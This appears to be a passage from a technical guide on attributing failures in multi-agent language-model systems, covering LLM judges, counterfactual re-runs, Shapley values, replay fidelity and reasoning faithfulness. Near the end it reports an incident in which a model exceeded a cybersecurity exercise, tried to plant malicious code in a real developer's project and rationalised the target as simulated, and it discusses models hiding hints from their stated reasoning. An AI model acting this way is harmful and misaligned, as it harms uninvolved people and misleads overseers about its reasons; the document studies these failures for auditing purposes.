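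Inserted errors can leave traces, however. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that uses only the words of one step at a time. In the two systems that record the agents' reasoning, it found the faulty step in 95% and 100% of runs. In one of them, the recorded reasoning stopped right after the inserted error in 310 of 311 runs. Judges trained on these logs found almost every error, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps. The accuracy of untrained judges fell by at most 9 points. DeFA uses ordinary models without extra training, so this shortcut probably doesn't explain its score.

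On AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes inserted and natural failures, GPT-4.1 and a similar word classifier both scored 50.3%. The classifier found 66% of the inserted errors and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of the inserted errors and 55% of the natural ones. Operators who need a judge for real failures should therefore test it on them.

### Whether one agent and one step are at fault

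All these scores assume that each failure has one correct attribution. Ma and colleagues re-examined the 29 Who&When runs in their test that used GAIA questions and considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own plan and error. In seven, the labelled step contained no clear error. In five, two agents shared the fault. For example, a lead agent told a web-browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem.

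GPT-5 chose the labelled step in 53% of the 15 clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. The samples are small, but the difference suggests that much of the judges' apparent failure comes from the labels.

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16% were marked by all three, and 56% were marked by just one. The researchers deliberately gave the experts no guidance on what a correct run should look like. More specific instructions would probably have reduced the disagreement but wouldn't have removed all of it, since one expert may expect agents to search the web first while another accepts starting with code.

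In and colleagues conclude that language models are better at attribution than Who&When suggested. They scored rankings of suspicious steps from 0 to 1, giving most credit for ranking the steps marked by all experts first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on the short logs and 0.44 on the long ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for random rankings. These scores show useful performance, but because they include partial credit, they don't show that the models could have found a single decisive step.

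Sometimes no agent is at fault, and a judge that must always name one can't report this. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched the Who&When logs for crashes. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter had stopped the lead agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. An agent may have made a serious mistake earlier in such a run, but the crash also removed any chance of recovery. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) excluded 12 of 100 failed runs because the agents' behaviour hadn't caused the failure.

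### Cause and assigned responsibility

The set $C(\tau)$ can have several members, because different corrections may each be enough. It can also be empty. For example, if one sub-agent had found the wrong 2024 revenue and another the wrong 2025 revenue, correcting either figure alone would still have given a wrong growth rate. It therefore helps to record four things separately.

The *first error* is the earliest mistake in the run, whether or not it mattered. The *decisive error* is the earliest mistake in $C(\tau)$. The *last chance* is the latest mistake in $C(\tau)$, where an agent could still have saved the run with the information it had. *Responsibility* belongs to whoever failed to do what their role required.

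| | If only "10%" counts as success | If a labelled forecast is good enough |
|---|---|---|
| First error | The Search agent stops at a forecast | The lead agent drops the forecast note |
| Decisive error | The same | The same |
| Last chance | The lead agent answers without ordering another search | The lead agent answers without mentioning the forecast |
| Responsibility | The Search agent, if its assignment asked for reported revenue; otherwise the lead agent | The lead agent |

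In the right-hand column, the lead agent contributed to the failure in three ways. It left the note out of its summary, trusted a result based on that summary, and asked the Review agent to check only the sum. Correcting any one of these might have prevented the failure. Under the definition, the summary counts as the step at fault only because it came first.

The first and the decisive error are the same here, but they often differ. Wang and colleagues had Claude re-read 88 of the Who&When runs and find the earliest fault whose effects reached the failure. In 37 runs, this fault came before the step that the human annotators had called decisive. Either the annotators overlooked an earlier decisive error, or correcting the earlier fault wouldn't have saved the run, and we can't tell which by reading alone. A judge's answer can also depend on its instructions. Under the prompt in *From Flat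 Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), the judge should prefer the earliest step when an error spreads through data, but there is also a tie-break for the first point that blocked recovery.

The last chance matters because agents often have the evidence they need. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from Who&When and another collection. In 72% of them, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In the revenue run, for example, the lead agent still had the Search agent's note when it wrote the answer. Repairing this step might prevent failures that start in many different places.

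An auditor can often establish responsibility from the log with more confidence than cause, because responsibility depends on the text of the instructions and assignments. The Calculation agent helped cause the false answer, but it did what the lead agent asked with the figures it received. The Review agent also did its job. If it had skipped the division, it would have failed in its role, although the answer would have been the same. The lead agent's responsibility may pass to the developer if the lead agent's standing instructions never required it to preserve caveats.

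### Recording a finding and its rivals

An attribution made by reading the log is a hypothesis, so the auditor should write down the alternatives and the evidence that would favour each. Asking several different models is a good way to find alternatives. A ranking that In and colleagues made by combining one answer each from GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-120b and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.50 on the Magentic-One logs, compared with 0.44 for three answers from Sonnet alone.

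A completed form for the revenue run might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Standard of success | Growth based on reported revenue, or on a forecast labelled as one |
| Failure | The answer presented forecast growth of 25% as fact |
| Evidence | Complete verbatim trajectory; company accounts |
| Reader | One person, who knew the right answer |
| Finding | The lead agent left the forecast note out of the hand-off (event 11) |
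| Correction | "2025: 50 million (forecast)" |
| Predicted result | The Calculation agent reports projected growth, and the lead agent keeps the label |
| Main doubt | The lead agent might drop the label when writing the answer |
| Rival 1 | The final answer was decisive. More likely if the lead agent drops the label even after a correct hand-off |
| Rival 2 | The search was decisive. More likely if the assignment asked for reported revenue and the annual report was online |
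| Rival 3 | The narrow review assignment was decisive. More likely if correcting the hand-off fails but a review of the sources catches the forecast |
| Cause outside the agents | None found; no crash or cut-off reply |
| Last chance | The lead agent's final answer |
| Responsibility | The lead agent; also the developer, if the instructions didn't mention caveats |
| Confidence | Hand-off 65%, final answer 20%, search 10%, other 5% |
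| Next test | Run the system again from the hand-off, with the note restored |

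## Re-running with one part changed to measure its effect

The next test listed at the end of the form for the revenue run is to run the system again from the hand-off with the forecast note restored. This test can settle more than further reading can, because the auditor sees what the agents do with the changed message. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, propose tests of this kind as a general standard. Under that standard, anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should restore the agent to the same state, change only that part of the history and let the agent continue.

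### The procedure

The auditor first writes down what counts as success, which part to change and how many runs to do, so that the results can't influence these choices. The auditor then restores a checkpoint just before the part in question, makes the change and lets every later agent respond afresh. After doing this many times, the auditor restores the same checkpoint equally often without the change. The estimated effect is the difference between the two success rates:

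$$\hat{\Delta} = \hat{p}_{\text{changed}} - \hat{p}_{\text{unchanged}}$$

The unchanged runs have to start from the same step as the changed ones, because the chance of recovery varies within a run. In one example from *ReplayRCA*, an agent handling a late-delivery refund failed because of a missing or incomplete email. Most of the 13 models that diagnosed the run replaced the email at step 43, which raised successes from one in five runs to four or five. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund at step 42, and all five runs failed. With the original refund, three of five runs from step 42 succeeded, so the proposed repair probably did harm, though an auditor without those unchanged runs would have concluded only that it didn't help.

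The unchanged runs in *ReplayRCA* keep the original action at the step being tested, whereas in *Causal Agent Replay* the model generates that step again too. An early step can then seem important only because the agents get another try at a later one. For example, regenerating the lead agent's opening plan in the revenue run would also give that agent a new chance to pass on the forecast note. *Causal Agent Replay* therefore selects the latest step at which regeneration still has a clear effect on whether the run succeeds.

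In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) similarly restarted coding agents from intermediate states of 107 failed runs to estimate the chance of success from each step. They compared the results with the mistakes LLM judges had marked. Judges from different model families agreed on the exact step in only 21 of 57 cases. The newest judges also found mistakes in 18 of 20 successful runs, so the mistakes judges find often do no harm.

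### Four changes that answer different questions

| Change | In the revenue run | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a message | Rewrite the hand-off as "2025: 50 million (forecast)" | Would a correct message have led to success? |
| Remove an agent | Leave out the Review agent | Does the system do better with this agent than without it? |
| Swap an agent's model | Give the Review agent a stronger model | Would another model do better in this role? |
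| Restore a full response | Send the Calculation agent the Search agent's whole reply | Did shortening the reply cause the failure? |

*Correcting a message* is the most direct test of a suspected mistake. Ma and colleagues do this by editing the lead agent's plan or its instructions to a sub-agent. If the run still fails, the auditor has to check that the sub-agent followed the new instruction before rejecting the hypothesis. The sub-agent may also be unable to follow it, for example if a web-browsing agent is told to search within a page but has no tool for that.

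*Removing an agent* measures what the agent contributes as the system now uses it. The Review agent checks only a sum that is already right, so the system would probably do about as well without it. The agent may still be useful, because it might catch the forecast if the lead agent asked it to open the sources. Removal can also change how the other agents behave, since the lead agent may do the missing work itself.

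*Swapping a model* tests the model together with its instructions. A strong model may do badly with a prompt written for a different model. If the new model comes from a different provider, it also can't read the old model's encrypted reasoning, so the swap changes two things at once. The auditor should swap only one agent's model to keep the result interpretable.

*Restoring a full response* uses text the system itself produced, so the auditor can't accidentally give the agents the answer. However, the restored text is longer and may contain several details besides the suspected one. If restoring the full response helps, the auditor can add only the forecast note in a second set of runs to check whether that detail is enough.

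Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, ran a large test of this last kind, although with a single agent that summarises its own history. The agent worked in AppWorld, a collection of simulated apps. At 590 points where the software had replaced recent history with a summary, they restored the apps' state and let the agent continue for up to five actions with either the summary or the full recent history, for a total of 4,640 continuations. On its first action, the agent made about 11 more blocked or faulty calls per 100 with the summary than with the full recent history. It also repeated more of its earlier calls.

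Another test by Min and colleagues suggests that more text is not always better. They sampled the agent's next action at the point where a run had ended. Under the tightest context limit, the agent ended the task in 45% of samples when given a summary, 67% when given its full history and 77% when given only the most recent text. An auditor who finds that a full response helps could therefore also try a short verbatim extract.

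### Why one changed run proves little

In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), Luan, Yu and colleagues measured how unstable multi-agent runs can be. They gave 200 web tasks to three multi-agent systems, all using DeepSeek V4 Flash at temperature 0, and collected 536 failures. Rerunning a failed task from the start reproduced the failure 68% of the time. Replaying the log up to the point of failure raised this to 81%. The remaining differences came partly from the models and websites after that point, and partly from errors by the LLM judge that compared the failures.

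Successful runs were even less stable. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 of them three times each, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed. At least one repeat failed for 39 of the 54 original runs.

Simply trying again, up to three times, repaired 6.9% of the failures, compared with 4.3% for asking the system to reflect on its mistakes and 3.7% for having another agent criticise its answer. Some of these repairs weren't real. In one task, the system had to work out how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. It never found the weather records, but one re-run guessed 30% from general knowledge and the automatic grader accepted it.

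If a system succeeds in 20% of unchanged re-runs, a useless change has a 20% chance of appearing to repair the failure in a single run. *ReplayRCA* shows that even failures chosen for their stability can turn into successes without any change. Continuations of its 62 failed runs succeeded only 3.5% of the time, on average, when the researchers repeated the original action at an early checkpoint, but 27.7% succeeded when they repeated the original action at randomly chosen steps.

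### The revenue case with 20 runs per condition

For the revenue run, the auditor counts an answer as correct if it uses reported revenue or labels the forecast as a forecast. Each test starts from the checkpoint just before the hand-off to the Calculation agent. The auditor tests two changes, separately and together. One is to send the Search agent's full response to the Calculation agent, and the other is to add "Open the sources" to the Review agent's assignment. These are the constructed results:

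| Condition | Correct runs | Success rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 of 20 | 0.20 | |
| Full Search response restored | 16 of 20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Review told to open the sources | 14 of 20 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Both | 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Four unchanged runs succeed because the lead agent still has the forecast note in its own context and sometimes mentions it in the answer. Restoring the response raises the success rate by 0.60. The standard error of this difference is

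$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{20} + \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{20}} = 0.126$$

and an approximate 95% interval is $0.60 \pm 1.96 \times 0.126$, or 0.35 to 0.85. Newcombe's method, which works better for small samples, gives 0.29 to 0.77. Either way, restoring the response clearly helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The auditor can't say which of the two changes works better. Their success rates differ by 0.10, with an approximate interval from −0.17 to 0.37. The usual aim when planning such a comparison is 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. At the 5% significance level, the number of runs needed per condition is about

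$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.16 + 0.21)}{0.01} \approx 290$$

For rates of 0.20 and 0.80, the same formula gives about 7, although it isn't very accurate for so few runs. Finding out whether a change makes a large difference therefore takes few runs, but ranking two good changes takes many.

All of these runs continue from one checkpoint of one task. They show what would have helped in this case, but even 290 runs wouldn't show whether the same change helps with other companies or questions. To find that out, the auditor needs more tasks, and should treat repeated runs of the same task as related when calculating the uncertainty.

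### Dividing the effect between two changes

In the revenue case, the two changes together raise the success rate by 0.70. Their separate gains add up to 1.10, which can't be the total because a success rate can't rise by more than 1. The gains overlap because a run that keeps the forecast note no longer needs the Review agent to find it.

The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, divides the combined gain without counting the overlap twice. It adds the changes one at a time in every possible order, and averages what each contributes when it joins. With $n$ changes, the value of change $i$ is

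$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \left[v(B \cup \{i\}) - v(B)\right]$$

where $B$ is the set of changes that come before $i$ in an order and $v$ is the success rate. With two changes there are only two orders to average, the case that *Shapley-Coop* (2025) works through for two cooperating agents. For the revenue run, this gives

$$\phi_{\text{Search}} = \frac{(0.80 - 0.20) + (0.90 - 0.70)}{2} = 0.40$$

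$$\phi_{\text{Review}} = \frac{(0.70 - 0.20) + (0.90 - 0.80)}{2} = 0.30$$

The values add up to 0.70, as they should. Each has a margin of error of about 0.17, so the order of the two is again uncertain. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), which uses Shapley values to train teams of agents, points out that a value can be negative. This happens when a part lowers the system's performance on average.

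The values divide the credit between two particular repairs, and adding a third, such as telling the lead agent to label forecasts in its answer, would change them. They therefore don't establish that the hand-off caused $0.40/0.70 = 57\%$ of the failure. They also don't account for the time each repair takes. Opening the sources adds time to every task, whereas passing on the full response adds almost none, so the operator may prefer to pass on the full response regardless of the ranking.

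### Backup causes and joint causes

The Shapley value can hide how two errors interact. If the revenue figures for 2024 and 2025 are both wrong, correcting only one has no effect. In a different run, a sub-agent makes an error, and the reviewer that would normally catch it makes one too. The run fails only when both errors occur, so correcting either one repairs it.

| | Success after correcting the first | After correcting the second | After correcting both | Shapley values |
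|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either error is enough to cause failure | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ and ½ |
| Failure needs both errors | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ and ½ |

The Shapley values are identical, but the operator must make two repairs in the first run and only one in the second. An auditor should therefore report the success rate for every combination as well as the Shapley values. *Causal Agent Replay* recovered nearly equal shares, 0.44 and 0.45, in a simulated failure that needed two errors. So far, the method has passed such tests only on small artificial models for which the researchers knew the right answer.

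Researchers who study *actual causality*, meaning what caused a particular event, describe the difference another way. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed in 2004 that a cause's degree of responsibility is $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that cause. Each wrong revenue figure has a responsibility of ½, since the outcome depends on it only after someone corrects the other. In the second run, each error has a responsibility of 1.

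*Backup causes* are harder to notice. Suppose the lead agent drops the forecast note, but the Calculation agent would have dropped it anyway. Correcting the hand-off then has no effect, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the lead agent's omission played no part in the original failure. To check for this, the auditor can read the changed runs that still failed and find where the note disappeared. If it disappeared in the Calculation agent's reply, the auditor should correct both steps in a new set of runs. In the revenue case, the auditor should start with the four runs that failed even after the response was restored.

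### Effects that pass through other agents

A change to one agent's message often affects the outcome by changing what other agents do. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI system that recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, and whose recommendations a clinician can override. If the AI recommended treatment C and the outcome was bad, but recommending treatment E would have led to recovery, E may be the better treatment. Recommending E might instead have prompted the clinician to step in and choose something else, in which case it would make less sense to blame the AI for not recommending E.

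Their *agent-specific effect* measures the part of an effect that passes through chosen agents. It compares three versions of events:

1. The AI recommends E, and everyone responds naturally.
2. The AI recommends C, as it really did.
3. The AI recommends C and takes all its later actions from version 2, but the clinician takes the actions from version 1.

The effect through the clinician is the chance of recovery in version 3 minus the chance in version 2. Triantafyllou and colleagues applied this measure to simulated treatments that had failed, looking for alternative AI actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. Even when the simulated clinician trusted the AI fairly strongly, close to 40% of these actions had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician alone.

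Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, split the total effect of an action into two parts. In their example, where a clinician and an AI treat a patient, one part comes through all their later decisions and the other through changes in the patient's condition. A different treatment at step 10 would have given a failed case an 82% chance of success. About 37 percentage points of that came from how the clinician and the AI would have responded, and 45 from the effect on the patient. They then use Shapley values to divide the 37 points between the clinician and the AI.

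These calculations need a model of how chance affected the original events, so that every version of those events uses the same random draws. The researchers assume that the possible results of each step have a known order and that a higher random draw never leads to a lower result. Their estimates could be far off when they used the wrong order. Text has no obvious order, and commercial models don't let auditors reuse random draws, so auditors of language-model agents usually have to settle for averages over new runs.

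The exact definition is also of little use for the revenue run, because the lead agent writes the final answer and every effect passes through it. An auditor can instead measure how much of the 0.60 gain depends on the Calculation agent. Restoring the Search response changes both what the Calculation agent reads and what the lead agent later sees in its own history. To separate these two routes, the auditor can keep the original hand-off but replace the Calculation agent's reply with replies from the restored runs, such as "Projected growth is 25%." If 13 of 20 such runs succeeded, the success rate would be 0.65, and the Calculation agent's reply would account for 0.45 of the 0.60 gain.

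### AgenTracer and later systems

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used re-runs to label failures automatically. For each failed run, DeepSeek-R1 received the log, any error messages and the right answer. Starting at the first step, it proposed a small correction that would not reveal the whole solution. The system then ran again from that step, and if it still failed, the procedure moved to the next step. The procedure labelled the first step whose correction led to success as the decisive error.

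The researchers also inserted errors into successful runs by corrupting an action at a random step and continuing from there. If the run then failed, they labelled the corrupted step as the decisive error. The two methods produced more than 2,000 labelled runs from six multi-agent systems. The researchers used these runs to train a small model, AgenTracer-8B, to find errors by reading a log.

The table shows its accuracy on the Who&When logs, without access to the right answers.

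| Model | Agent, CaptainAgent | Step, CaptainAgent | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer-8B | 64% | 37% | 64% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51% | 39% | 50% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 26% | 52% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 60% | 6% | 40% | 3% |

Training made the small model much better at finding the step, bringing it to about the level of Claude Sonnet 4. On the Magentic-One logs, the two differed by a single log. Over all 184 logs, AgenTracer-8B found the right step in about 32%, well below DeFA's 52.7%. Feedback from AgenTracer-8B also improved three existing multi-agent systems by 4.8% to 14.2% over repeated attempts. Two other feedback methods did worse, but Luan and colleagues' results suggest that plain retries would have been a useful comparison.

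The labels are less certain than they seem, because the published procedure does only one re-run per step and has no unchanged runs for comparison. Suppose the real error is at step 10, and the system has a 10% chance of recovering by luck each time it restarts from one of the nine earlier steps. The procedure then has a $1 - 0.9^9 = 61\%$ chance of wrongly labelling one of those nine as the error. With inserted errors, the problem is instead that runs can fail by chance. If a system normally succeeds 80% of the time, a harmless edit will still seem to cause failure in 20% of cases.

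Later researchers have improved on this. Who&When Pro used exact replays to produce 12,326 labels. Ma and colleagues test a separate hypothesis for each attempt within a failed run. Their edits turned 18% to 28% of failed attempts into successes on two sets of general tasks, and 49% on a set of maths problems. They could confirm or reject 30% to 60% of their hypotheses. Several different edits could often repair the same failure.

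Luan and colleagues used rules and an LLM judge to look for suspicious steps, then replayed the log up to one of those steps and continued the run with a repair instruction. This repaired 20.2% of their 536 failures in one attempt. Intervening at a random step, without any diagnosis, repaired 3.7%. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing the right step and how much from the instruction.

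The strongest current models are fairly good at choosing a useful change. In *ReplayRCA*, the best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 points by replacing a single action. But none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, and all 13 models left the same five of the 62 failures unrepaired. A successful repair doesn't mean the model has found the original cause. If an agent skips a policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40, correcting either step may work.

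Developers can also insert faults before anything has gone wrong. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes software that changes the responses an agent receives from its tools. Across five agent configurations, agents passed about 92% of tests in which tool calls failed, but only 48% of tests in which tools returned faulty data. The developer of the revenue system could similarly add forecasts to search results and count how often the final answer labels them as forecasts.

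### Edits that could not have happened

A change can create a situation that would never arise in a real run. Suppose an auditor edits the log to show that the Search agent downloaded the annual report, but doesn't put the report in the shared folder. The Review agent then looks for a missing file, and the auditor learns nothing about the original failure from its confusion. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn about changing the history without changing the environment to match. The auditor can avoid this by adding the file or restarting from before the download.

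The apparent source of the added text can also affect the result. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who presented the same false claim to models either as their own earlier thought or as text from a user, a tool or memory. Depending on the case, the models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from another source. If an auditor adds the forecast note as a new message from the user, the re-run may therefore succeed because of the user's apparent authority. The note should go into the lead agent's hand-off, where it would have been in a correct run.

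Corrections can also reveal too much, for example by giving the agents the actual revenue of 44 million. *ReplayRCA* limits this by discarding or shortening free text in the replacement action, so the diagnosing model can't send the agent a plan. The agent can also produce the alternatives itself. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a method called C3, which keeps the history before a decision unchanged, samples other messages from the same agent and compares the results. The agent could have written any of these messages, but they may not include the correction the auditor wants to test.

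Even a realistic edit makes the text longer or interrupts its usual pattern. Pakhomov and Nijkamp include placebo edits of the same length among the possible controls. In the revenue case, the auditor could add an equally long but irrelevant sentence to the Review agent's assignment. If that also raised the success rate, the auditor should attribute less of the improvement to the instruction to open the sources.

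### Environments that cannot be reset

A saved state can omit something that affects later steps. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment whose tools fail at random, using fixed actions and no language model. They restored 24 saved states several times each. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but with a tool failure rate of 20%, they differed from the original run in 20 of the 24 cases. The saved states omitted the position in the random number sequence that determined when tools failed, and adding it removed every difference. The final grades were the same in all cases, so comparing grades would not have revealed the fault. An auditor should compare restored runs with the original run, because comparing them only with each other can miss this kind of fault.

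In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed the recorded code of 71 failed AppWorld runs. With the original settings, 42 replays matched in printed output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random numbers before every interaction, 68 matched. Most of the extra mismatches under the original settings were in the text about when a login would expire, and only four runs had different database changes. The text differences didn't affect recorded code, but a language model that read them might have acted differently.

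Two restored states can pass all these checks and still differ. In one case, both of Liu and Lu's reconstructions matched the original. Liu and Lu then logged out of the current session in each and tried to use an earlier login. It worked in one reconstruction but failed in the other, where resetting the random numbers had given every login the same token, so logging out once had cancelled them all.

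Live websites are a particular problem for changed runs, because the agents may make new calls that the saved results don't cover. Even a repeated call can return a different result. In one of Luan and colleagues' runs, Wikipedia answered a call normally the first time but refused it during the replay because it had received too many requests. The auditor can at least alternate changed and unchanged runs, so that any change in the website affects both about equally.

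### Keeping the cost down

The revenue case needs 80 runs for two changes. With ten possible changes there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, and running each 20 times would take 20,480 runs. *Causal Agent Replay* reduces the number of runs by sampling random orders for the Shapley calculation and stopping at a fixed budget, which widens the margins of error.

Some methods replace re-runs with a model's judgement. *CausalFlow* (2026) runs the corrected version of programming and maths tasks, but uses a language model to predict the outcome of web-browsing tasks. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) estimates Shapley values from a single log by having a model judge which agents' work supported the answer. These methods cost much less than re-runs, but their results are predictions, with the same weaknesses as other judgements from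 a log. An auditor who uses them should run some of the predicted cases to check how often the predictions are right.

It is usually better to read the log first, choose a few plausible changes, and try each in a small number of runs. The most promising change then needs a larger set of fresh runs. Suppose an auditor tries ten useless changes five times each, and the system succeeds 20% of the time regardless. There is a 45% chance that at least one change will have three or more successes in its five runs. Including those runs in the final estimate would make the change look better than it is.

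## What a log cannot show about why an agent acted

Re-runs can show that a message changed the outcome without showing why an agent wrote it. The operator of the revenue system may also need to know the reason. If the lead agent left out the forecast note because it considered the note unimportant, the operator could explain in the agent's instructions why caveats matter. If it was keeping to a word limit, the explanation would help little, and the operator should raise the limit.

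### Three claims about one action

Suppose the lead agent's reasoning trace contains the sentence "The Calculation agent needs only the two figures." An auditor might make three claims about the missing note:

| Claim | In the revenue run | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did X | The lead agent sent the assignment without the forecast note | The exact text of the assignment, saved by a recorder outside the agent |
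| The agent wrote that it did X because of Y | Its reasoning gives the Calculation agent's needs as the reason | The exact text of the reasoning |
| Y caused X | The lead agent would have kept the note if it had thought the Calculation agent needed it | Runs in which Y differs and everything else stays the same |

A complete log settles the first claim. It also settles the second if the provider returns the raw reasoning, but most commercial providers return a summary at best. The third claim is about a difference between two probabilities:

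$$P(X \mid do(Y)) - P(X \mid do(\text{not } Y))$$

Here $do(Y)$ means that an experimenter makes Y true and changes nothing else. A log records one run in which X and Y occurred together, so it gives neither probability.

Suppose the lead agent's instructions also limit assignments to ten words. The assignment it wrote, "2024: 40 million. 2025: 50 million. Compute the growth rate," has exactly ten, and the agent never mentions the limit in its reasoning. The log could be identical whether the agent dropped the note because it seemed irrelevant or because including it would have exceeded the limit.

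To find out, the auditor restores the checkpoint before the hand-off and runs the lead agent 20 times in each of three conditions. The agent omits the note in 18 runs when nothing is changed, in 5 when the word limit is removed, and in 15 when the limit stays but an added line explains that the Calculation agent needs to know which figures are forecasts. In these constructed results, the word limit has a large effect, although the agent never mentioned it. The reason the agent gave may have had no effect, since a drop from 18 to 15 could easily be chance.

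*Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent, describes a similar test of faithfulness. The researcher changes the factor presented as decisive in the model's reasoning and checks whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Other tests involve removing knowledge from the model or examining its internal workings. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), training a model to do better on one measure of faithfulness may not improve its score on another. An auditor who reports that a model is "80% faithful" should therefore state which test produced the figure.

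### Hints that models use without mentioning

Researchers can test whether a model mentions an influence by creating the influence themselves. Yanda Chen and colleagues did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by asking models questions with and without a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If a model gives the hinted answer because of the hint, a faithful reasoning trace should mention the hint. According to the summary of the result in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models acknowledged relying on the hint in less than 20% of cases.

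How often a model describes the influence of a hint depends on the model and the hint. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025), DeepSeek-R1 did so 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that this study used only one set of exam questions and one kind of hint, which appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people.

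A model that doesn't mention a hint may also have given the same answer without it. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, gave a small open-weight model 100 stories in which readers strongly agreed that the author had behaved badly. A hint suggested that the author had done nothing wrong. The model agreed with the hint in 95% of cases, but it had given the same answer in 37% without the hint. If the hint never caused the model to abandon that answer, about $37/95 = 39\%$ of the matching answers would have occurred anyway. A perfectly faithful model might then cite the hint as a reason in only the remaining 61%.

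Du and colleagues also measured whether the reasoning affected the answer. They re-ran the model from each step of its reasoning to find steps that lastingly changed the probability of its final answer by more than 10 percentage points. At least one such step appeared in 58% of responses without the hint, but in only 15% with it. With the hint, the model had usually settled on its answer before it began to reason, so even a sentence that mentioned the hint often made no difference to the answer.

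### A stated reason tested after a real incident

A 2026 incident let auditors test an agent's stated reason for a harmful action. In July, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network, with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it tried to get malicious code into the project of a software developer unconnected to the exercise. It wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated.

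The transcript supports the claims that the agent attempted the attack and that it wrote that its targets weren't real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested the third claim, that it attacked because it took the developer for a simulation. They compacted the transcript just before the attack and added to the summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real person and that the agent was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tool results. Separately, they asked it about the developer and the limits of the exercise.

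After about four additions of information about the victim, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section forbidding the attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

This is strong evidence against the simple explanation that the agent attacked because it lacked evidence that the developer was real. It is weaker evidence about what the model assumed while working, because its answer to a direct question may differ from the assumption it acted on. The result also depended on how the question was worded. Five other models frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. But when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the developer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three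 of the models, including Mythos 5.

The researchers' own explanation is *motivated reasoning*, in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue its task. For example, Mythos 5 found a file of instructions for an AI coding tool in the developer's project and inferred that the developer was an AI agent, although human developers who use such tools keep the same kind of file. The researchers identified 15 types of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the developer was simulated. They suspect that training which favours completing tasks is responsible, but call their evidence relatively indirect because they lack details of the training.

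In many runs, the agent stated no reason for its action, so there was none to test. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm.

### Re-running the reasoning itself

An auditor who can restart a model partway through its reasoning can test single sentences. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied this method to 20 reasoning traces from a 14-billion-parameter model working on hard maths problems. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it. From the second group, they used only those in which the model wrote something with a different meaning in its place. They then compared the final answers using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

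$$D = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

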